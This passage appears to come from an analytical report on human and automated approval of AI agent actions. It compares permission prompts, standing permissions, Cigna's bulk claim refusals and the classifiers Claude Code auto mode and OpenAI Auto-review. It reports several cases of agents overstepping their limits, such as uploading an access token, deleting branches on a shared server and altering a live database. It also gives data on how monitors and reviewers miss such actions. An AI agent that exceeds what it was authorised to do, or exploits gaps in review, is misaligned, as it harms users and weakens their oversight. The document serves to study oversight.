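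Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison and published the result to justify making it the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects. Someone might reasonably approve a destructive command in an environment that exists only for a study, and look harder if their own files were at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful than normal. The true detection rate for developers on their own code could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier on these commands. (The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no idea of how many safe ones the classifier would block.)

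A smaller experiment had a much less lopsided result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who decided on every action blocked roughly 60% of those seven and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

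Bad requests were much rarer in Anthropic's test than in Yan's experiment, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Almost two in five of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among possibly dozens of ordinary prompts. Real agents probably misbehave much less often than those in Yan's experiment, so Anthropic's design is more realistic in this respect. Yan's participants also answered at most 18 prompts, about things like spending money and deleting messages, which need no technical knowledge to judge.

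The results from Yan's third group suggest that the number of prompts is not the only problem. These participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They mostly chose "ask". The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet this group blocked only around 40% of the overreach. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The designs differed in several ways, so the rules may have done harm that fewer prompts could not offset. But an organisation cannot assume that people who receive fewer requests will examine each one more closely.

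### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans for whole tasks. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people examine the plans but click through the prompts.

Users are probably better at reviewing plans than permission prompts. They see a plan before the work starts, while they are still thinking about what they want, so they can judge it against their goal. A permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of a single command, and the user may not remember which step of the task it belongs to. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work because nothing has been built yet, while refusing a command can stall a task that is nearly finished.

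Approving a plan may even make people less careful about the commands that follow. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. If they have just read and corrected the plan, they may feel they have already approved its steps. But agents don't always keep to their plans, and users would be less alert to a dangerous command that was never in the plan.

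But plans may need changing more often. Anthropic concedes that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of commands and 39% of plans deserved rejection, people could be examining both perfectly. Rejecting a plan may also mean only that the user wants one step changed, while refusing a command usually means the user has decided it should not run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools let people distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a tool offers only "yes" and "no", its rejection rate counts both kinds of refusal together.

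The tester study supports Anthropic's reading for commands, since people approved most of the plainly dangerous ones. It leaves the question open for plans, because it included no deliberately bad ones. People could reject many plans over details of style and still miss most of the dangerous ones, such as a plan with a step that would delete a database.

Even so, people probably give more thought to a few requests about the purpose of the work than to many about its mechanics. *Let the Agent Do It?* also found that practitioners vary their oversight with the risk and importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have, so their attention is not a fixed stock that every request uses up equally.

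### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can lead even experts into serious errors. Hudes, a physician, describes an example in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* Researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care, together with AI advice. When the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful option, the physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The rate of harmful choices is probably lower in everyday use, because advice designed to mislead may be harder to resist than an ordinary mistake.

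Trust can also build up with use. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When the systems later gave wrong answers, the people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. An organisation that measures only speed would still prefer the system that gives direct answers.

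A trial published in November 2026 shows how poorly people can detect AI malfunctions even without time pressure. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants worked at their own pace, could replay each recording as often as they liked and could take a break halfway through. An AI system gave a recommendation for each recording, and the researchers told participants it had been 96% accurate in validation.

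The researchers had set the recommendations to get worse, from 90% right in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that and none in the last ten. In those last ten, the sound and picture of the heartbeat came from different recordings, as another sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted some of the bad advice, since following all of it would have left them with a score of zero at the end. But in the first block, when the AI was still good, they did worse than the AI. From the second block onwards, they did worse than people who judged the same recordings without help. People working with the AI therefore never did better than both unaided people and the AI alone.

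A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Half of the participants did this, and it did not help overall. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial answers had not become less accurate over the session, so they must have switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Their confidence in those initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants who disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves.

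Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Each block of the trial had only ten cases, and the blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The mismatch between sound and picture makes the last block hard to interpret. Real systems rarely go from 90% to zero in an afternoon, and a doctor with a patient in the room has other information to go on. Still, overload cannot explain what happened, because the participants had only 40 cases and faced no queue or deadline.

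More time would therefore not necessarily have helped. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for a physician's judgement to protect patients: time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The participants in the trial had time and made the final decision. They lacked accurate knowledge of the system, because their figure for its accuracy was out of date and nobody told them which of their answers were right.

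Without that feedback, a single reviewer has little chance of noticing a moderate decline. A physician who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would agree with a 90% accurate AI in 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 56%. Over ten cases, the difference is about two agreements, which could easily be luck. Over 1,000 cases, it is 740 agreements against 560, which anyone keeping count would notice. In the last block, the same physician would agree with the AI only twice in ten cases, which is much harder to overlook. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting malfunctions, since they can monitor a system across many patients and physicians.

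## How automatic approval takes over from review

A tired or trusting reviewer still judges each case, however poorly. But review can also be replaced by approval that involves no judgement. This happens in five main ways, which differ in who chooses them and in how easy it is to tell afterwards that nobody examined the case.

| Route | What triggers it | Who decides | What the log shows | How to undo it |
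|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive clicking | Many similar requests | Nobody, since it is a habit | A human approval for each case | Send fewer or more varied requests |
| Standing permission | Repeated prompts for the same thing | The user or an administrator | One grant, then actions without approvals | Delete the rule |
| Bulk approval | More cases than anyone has time to open | Whoever designs the process | A named person's approval on every case | Reopen cases, usually after an appeal |
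| Time limit that approves | No answer by the deadline | Whoever sets the deadline | An expired deadline, if the system records it | Revoke the approval, if that is still possible |
| Higher threshold for review | Pressure to shorten the queue | Whoever tunes the system | No review record for the cases that now pass | Lower the threshold and check a sample of what passed |

Reflexive clicking and bulk approval are nominal review, because a person's approval is on record. The other three are automatic approval in the strict sense, because no person decides the individual case.

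### Clicking without reading

Of the routes to automatic approval, reflexive clicking is the hardest to reverse. An organisation can delete a rule or change a deadline, but it can change a habit only by changing the conditions that produce it. The approvals already given will stand unless someone reopens the cases.

Automatic approval is sometimes visible in the log. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, publishes guidance for people who build AI agents. One page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends recording both when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer answered. A reviewer who approves a ten-page report two seconds after the notification has not read it. A gap of twenty minutes proves much less, since the reviewer may have spent most of that time on something else.

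### Standing permissions

Users can also avoid prompts by giving permission in advance. In Claude Code they can click "don't ask again", write an allow-rule that lists commands the agent may run without asking, or turn off all prompts.

AWS calls these permissions "persistent trust grants" and says they move human judgement from the moment of the action to the moment of the grant. That can be sensible for routine operations. AWS recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, pattern or resource and making sure someone can audit and revoke it. It also recommends either excluding riskier operations or asking for confirmation again at intervals. It advises against "wildcard" grants, which cover every future operation of a given type, because they remove human oversight of all those operations.

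Many Claude Code users have given it advance permission to do nearly anything. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. In practice, the interpreter rule also permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

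It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent almost unlimited permission. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about half of the rule-writers had done so, which is 24% of all active users.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command. The 25% is stronger evidence of automatic approval, because those sessions started with no prompts for the user to review. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks and, at that pace, would reach 100% within a year.

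These figures don't show why people turned the prompts off. Some may have been running the agent where it could do no damage. But Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted an automated check because its engineers were getting tired of permission prompts and being driven to bypass checks entirely. Anthropic made such a check the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, so current behaviour may differ.

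Deleting a standing permission takes seconds, but someone has to remember that it exists. Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules while the automated check is on, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who returns to manual approval to be more careful may therefore never see many of the approval prompts.

### From approving to monitoring

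Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

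Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, not less. They stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic attributes this gradual change to a "steady accumulation of trust".

Both trends fit this reading, but neither shows that monitoring catches the mistakes that approval was meant to catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but many interruptions had little to do with checking. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and each turn may contain many actions.

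The comparison also mixes different kinds of users. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn prompts off from the start. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may be people switching to a setting they already preferred. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

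Monitoring gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Bainbridge put the limit of a watcher's attention at about half an hour, so the longest turns now exceed it.

Whether stepping in late is good enough depends on what the agent has already done. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, which is a small share but still about 8,000 actions. People also seemed to be less involved in more complex work. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic regards both figures as upper bounds.

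Anthropic argues from these results that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if lawmakers agreed, but the argument is reasonable for software, which people can test before release. Anthropic concedes that the shift to monitoring may be slower or look different where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. For example, a referee who watched Nevada's tool draft a ruling would learn little about whether the ruling was right.

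### Cigna's bulk refusals

In bulk approval, a qualified person still signs, but signs so many cases at once that they cannot examine any of them. The best-documented example is the American health insurer Cigna, whose system proposed denying payment for treatment. A doctor who approved a batch of these proposals was denying the patients' claims.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system in March 2023. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. After a patient has had the treatment, software compares the claim with the list. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took "all of 10 seconds".

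Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 cases in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. That comes to about 100 hours. At four minutes each, the same refusals would have required 20,000 hours, or more than 80 doctors working six hours a day on nothing else. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the PxDx system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

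Before PxDx, Cigna often approved small claims automatically because paying them cost less than refusing them. A refusal went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. PxDx made refusals cheap. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve damage test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and it went ahead. Claims for the test were still decided without anyone opening the file, but Cigna no longer bore the cost when the automatic decision was wrong.

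Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. One patient who did was a physician with a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna disputes this account. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes its position that PxDx is a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payment for common, low-cost treatments and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna adds that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if it refuses a claim. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without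 examining them, but declined to give details. In its court answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary, as well as to speed up payment. The quality of the review depends on what the doctors looked at before they signed, so it makes little difference whether matching claims against a list counts as an algorithm.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors had made those decisions. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected a reading of the plan that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors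 who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The judge let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. A court at that stage takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, because the plaintiffs called it speculative but offered no evidence of their own.

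The case has not yet come to trial. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million plan members, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. In August, both sides had proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna have until January 11, 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs until March 15 to reply. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

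### When nobody answers in time

Without a time limit, one absent reviewer can hold up a case forever. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists this as a common mistake. AWS recommends passing a timed-out request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. According to its security guidance, a safe default typically means blocking the operation. Neither page suggests approving a risky action because nobody replied, although AWS lets medium-risk actions go ahead immediately as long as the operator knows about them.

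European Union law has the opposite default for some official permits. The Services Directive, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), covers authorisations that businesses need before they can offer certain services. Under Article 13(4), if the authority does not respond in time, the authorisation "shall be deemed to have been granted".

Several conditions limit this rule. The authority must fix the period and publish it in advance, and the period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. If the case is complex, the authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, but it must notify the applicant and give reasons before the original period ends. It must also acknowledge each application and, where the rule applies, state that silence will count as approval. Countries may adopt a different arrangement if an overriding public interest justifies it, including a legitimate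 interest of third parties.

Under this default, the applicant can start work even if the authority is slow. Customers and neighbours bear the risk that nobody checked the business, which is presumably why the exception mentions third parties. If silence meant refusal, the applicant would bear the consequences of the delay instead. Silent refusals would also fit badly with Article 10(6), under which authorities in the European Union must give full reasons for a refusal but not for a grant.

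The same choice arises with AI agents when the time limit for review runs out. Blocking the action makes the person who wanted the work done wait, while approving it risks harming people who may have had no part in the decision.

The example office receives 900 cases a day and can review 720, so with a time limit on review, a fifth of its cases would soon be approved automatically. Suppose reviewers take the oldest case first and the limit is two working days. The backlog reaches 1,440 after eight days, and from then on 180 cases a day run out of time. With a five-day limit, cases start to expire on day 20 instead, but still at 180 a day, and the rest wait about five days rather than two. Extending the limit therefore delays automatic approval without reducing the share of cases that nobody examines.

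If 180 cases reach the limit each day and 5% are wrong, approving them all lets through 9 wrong cases, while blocking them all holds up 171 sound ones. Approving does less damage only if letting through a wrong case is less than 19 times as harmful as blocking a sound one. That may be true of small changes to a website, but it is hardly true of commands that could delete a database. An organisation may choose to approve both kinds if it hears complaints about the 171 blocked cases but never learns of the 9 errors.

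Blocking expired cases doesn't remove the overload, because people can resubmit them. If they resubmit all 180, the number of cases without a decision still grows by 180 a day, though some are now with the submitters and so not counted in the office's backlog. Approving expired cases lets someone get a bad case through by submitting so many others that it expires before anyone reaches it. If reviewers do the easy cases first, the ones that expire will tend to be the hard ones.

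The log should distinguish silent approvals, which take effect when no reviewer responds in time, from reviewers' decisions, so that people can identify which ones to undo. The Services Directive leaves countries free to revoke an authorisation when the business no longer meets its conditions, but nobody can recall an email that an agent has already sent to a customer.

### Raising the threshold for review

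An organisation can also send fewer cases to reviewers by raising the risk score or sum of money above which a case needs review. The review statistics may well improve, since they no longer cover the cases that now pass automatically. An auditor would have to compare the old and new settings to discover the change.

Raising the threshold can be a reasonable response to overload. If the risk scores are accurate enough, a higher threshold lets through the 180 safest cases a day, whereas a time limit lets through the 180 that have waited longest. AWS advises looking for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjusting the thresholds accordingly. Fatigue is a good reason to change something, but it isn't evidence that the cases have become safer. An organisation may still raise the threshold because its reviewers are struggling and then describe the extra cases as low-risk.

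Sometimes the system's vendor sets the threshold. In the automatic review mode of Cursor, a coding tool, lists of permitted commands or a closed-off environment already cover many of the agent's actions. A classifier judges most of the others and blocks about 4% of those it sees. The agent often finds another way to proceed after a block, so only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. If the vendor adjusted the classifier, developers at many companies would see more or fewer approval requests without having chosen the change. Anthropic likewise set the limits for Claude Code, whose automated check returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

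### Why quiet approvals lead to more volume

If automatic approvals cause no visible harm, managers have a reason to increase volume. Reviewers then have less time for each case, so they click faster and find standing permissions and higher thresholds more attractive. They also record fewer errors than they would have with more time, so the next increase looks safe too.

Delay makes this feedback loop worse. Suppose the example office starts at 720 cases a day, with four minutes for each, and adds 10% every month as long as nobody complains. After six months it handles about 1,275 cases a day, with roughly two and a quarter minutes for each. If a wrong approval takes six months to come to light, the first complaints are about cases that reviewers had four minutes to examine, so the manager would be judging the current workload by the results of a much lighter one.

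Removing one approval step can also add work at the next. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use the automated check submit about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive already, but any extra code they produce still needs a reviewer. Volume is growing for other reasons too. According to Anthropic's economic research, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

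A lack of complaints is weak evidence that decisions were right. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter critical of insurers, gives figures for private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older Americans. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. An insurer that counted every refusal without a successful appeal as correct would put its accuracy at about 90%, although nobody had looked again at 88% of the refusals. (Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody contested may contain fewer errors.)

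Where the default is approval, complaints are usually an even poorer guide to errors than they were at Cigna, because an applicant who receives a permit by mistake has good reason not to report it, whereas a patient who is wrongly refused has a reason to object.

An absence of visible harm may also mean that the system works well. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest coding tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions could equally mean that people had stopped checking the work. The higher success rate suggests otherwise, though Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

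An organisation can get better evidence by having someone carefully re-examine a random sample of automatically approved cases before raising the volume. If 100 such cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. If the example office automatically approves 180 cases a day, about five of them could still be wrong.

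## Replacing the human approver with an automated check

An organisation can keep the approval step but have software examine each case and decide. This is still automatic approval, but the software can stop a bad case, whereas a standing permission or an expired deadline lets cases through unexamined. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, using a second AI model as a classifier.

### From research preview to default

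Before auto mode, Claude Code users tired of approval prompts could safely avoid them by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but this took work to set up, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to turning prompts off. Auto mode was a research preview on the Team plan, and Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments.

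Auto mode reached the Pro plan in May and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June, according to Anthropic's weekly notes. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On September 28, according to its release notes, Anthropic extended the default to every plan and provider for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless someone had chosen another mode. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

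Anthropic has also scaled back auto mode in some cases. In late September it made auto mode the default for some unattended runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a later version starts unattended runs in manual mode again. In these runs, manual mode refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance. Manual mode is also the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

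### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first checks each proposed action against the user's own rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

Auto mode lets edits inside the project through because developers can review them later through version control, which records changes to the code. That reasoning depends on someone reading the edits, and Duma and colleagues found that most agent-written pull requests in their GitHub sample had no review. By default, however, the classifier stops the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

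The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It treats any action the user has not authorised as forbidden, even if it would help with the task. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. The classifier would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

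To save time, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about that action and makes the final decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the run is unattended and there is no user to ask, the current version skips the blocked action and keeps working, whereas the March design ended the run. If Anthropic's server doesn't return a decision on an action it was supposed to check, Claude Code blocks the action, in line with AWS's advice to block when no reviewer answers.

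### Error rates, and an example

Anthropic tested the classifier in March on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user wanted. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, for example, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones.

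The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards. It omits overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those cases.

Anthropic published error rates for the classifier's quick check by itself, which missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. If the check judged 10,000 actions and 10 of them were dangerous, at those rates it would on average miss 0.66 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 849 ordinary ones.

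| Check | Dangerous actions that pass | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Quick check only | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |

The slower, two-stage check lets through one more dangerous action but blocks about 810 fewer sound ones. This is better overall if a dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much damage as blocking a sound one. A wrongly blocked action usually makes the agent retry once, while deleting a database could easily do more damage than 780 retries, so by this measure alone the quick check might be better for some work. But the quick check would also bring the prompts back, because at its error rate a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 for the two-stage check.

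Even with both stages, about five in six blocks are mistakes. A user who looked into them would usually be right to overrule the classifier, and might get used to doing so.

The table has no row for human reviewers because their detection rate is not comparable with the classifier's 17%. The 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's tester study would let 8.6 of the 10 dangerous actions pass, but it comes from planted, clearly dangerous commands, while the classifier's figure comes from real actions at Anthropic.

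### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

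These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the monitoring flagged all 63 in each mode that contained serious harm. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which may give the monitoring more harmless activity to flag. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

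Auto mode was still optional, so users had also chosen which mode to use. A developer might have switched to manual approval before working on a live database, where serious harm is more likely than in a practice project, whoever approves the commands. This would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison could instead be biased against auto mode if people gave it their longest and most ambitious tasks.

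Standing permissions further complicate the comparison. Many users had them, so some of the harmful commands in "manual" sessions may have run without a prompt. The figures are decent evidence that auto mode was not much more harmful than manual approval as people actually used it, but much weaker evidence that it would cut serious harm by more than half if the same people did the same work in both modes. To find that out, Anthropic would need to assign sessions to each mode at random.

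### Outside tests and criticism

Independent tests have been less favourable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave an agent 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through about four in five of the unsafe actions and blocked about one in five of the safe ones. The agent safely completed only a slightly larger share of tasks than it did with no check.

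Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be right at the edge of what the user had authorised. They also question the exemption for edits inside the project. The chance to review a change later is less reassuring if the folder contains files that control a running system.

The classifier seems to handle malicious actions better than ambiguous ones. In a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic's own review of the classifier's March errors also suggests that ambiguity is the greater problem. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

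Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to carry out the request, or a mistake along the way, could cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. But the agent completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0% compared with 57.4%, partly because it more often declined or stopped to ask. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on a different model from the one Anthropic uses, and they were promoting a rival approval system, so the result is only a rough guide to the product. It still suggests that the benefit over no check can be modest.

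Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected to the approach when it first appeared because an AI-based check can give different answers to the same case. He preferred a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections. In August he accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the planted commands in the tester study would still have got past it, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

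### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer. Its coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands inside the sandbox without review. Actions outside those limits require approval, and in Auto-review mode the request goes to a separate AI agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, this changes the reviewer without expanding Codex's permissions.

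Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review 720 requests instead of three.

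In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. This is good evidence that it rarely blocks requests users would allow, but weak evidence that it is safe, since a tired user also approves nearly everything. It caught 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic cases of overreach. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% in March, but on real cases, so these figures don't show which system is safer.

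Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. OpenAI's testing found that it wrongly approved some commands, and it checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. OpenAI does not present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is trying to do. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises organisations to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

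### Tired approvers and careful ones

Whether an automated check makes an organisation safer depends on what it replaces. In March Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. In August it compared auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts and found that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. Both can be true, because an automated check may work better than a tired approver but worse than a careful one.

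The tester study strongly supports the claim about tired or inattentive approvers. The claim about careful ones is harder to judge, because nobody has published a test of demonstrably careful reviewers on the same commands. But careful users have one clear advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant, and the classifier's typical mistake in March was to misread what the user had agreed to.

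Care takes time, though. Suppose a careful reviewer would catch 95% of the dangerous actions in the earlier example and needs 15 seconds for each of the 10,000 prompts. The reviewer would let through 0.5 dangerous actions instead of 1.7, at a cost of about 42 hours. That is 35 hours for each additional dangerous action stopped, which may be worth paying to protect a hospital's records but hardly to protect a practice project. And very few people would still be catching 95% by the end. (Where a law requires human oversight, a better detection rate may not be enough to justify removing the person anyway.)

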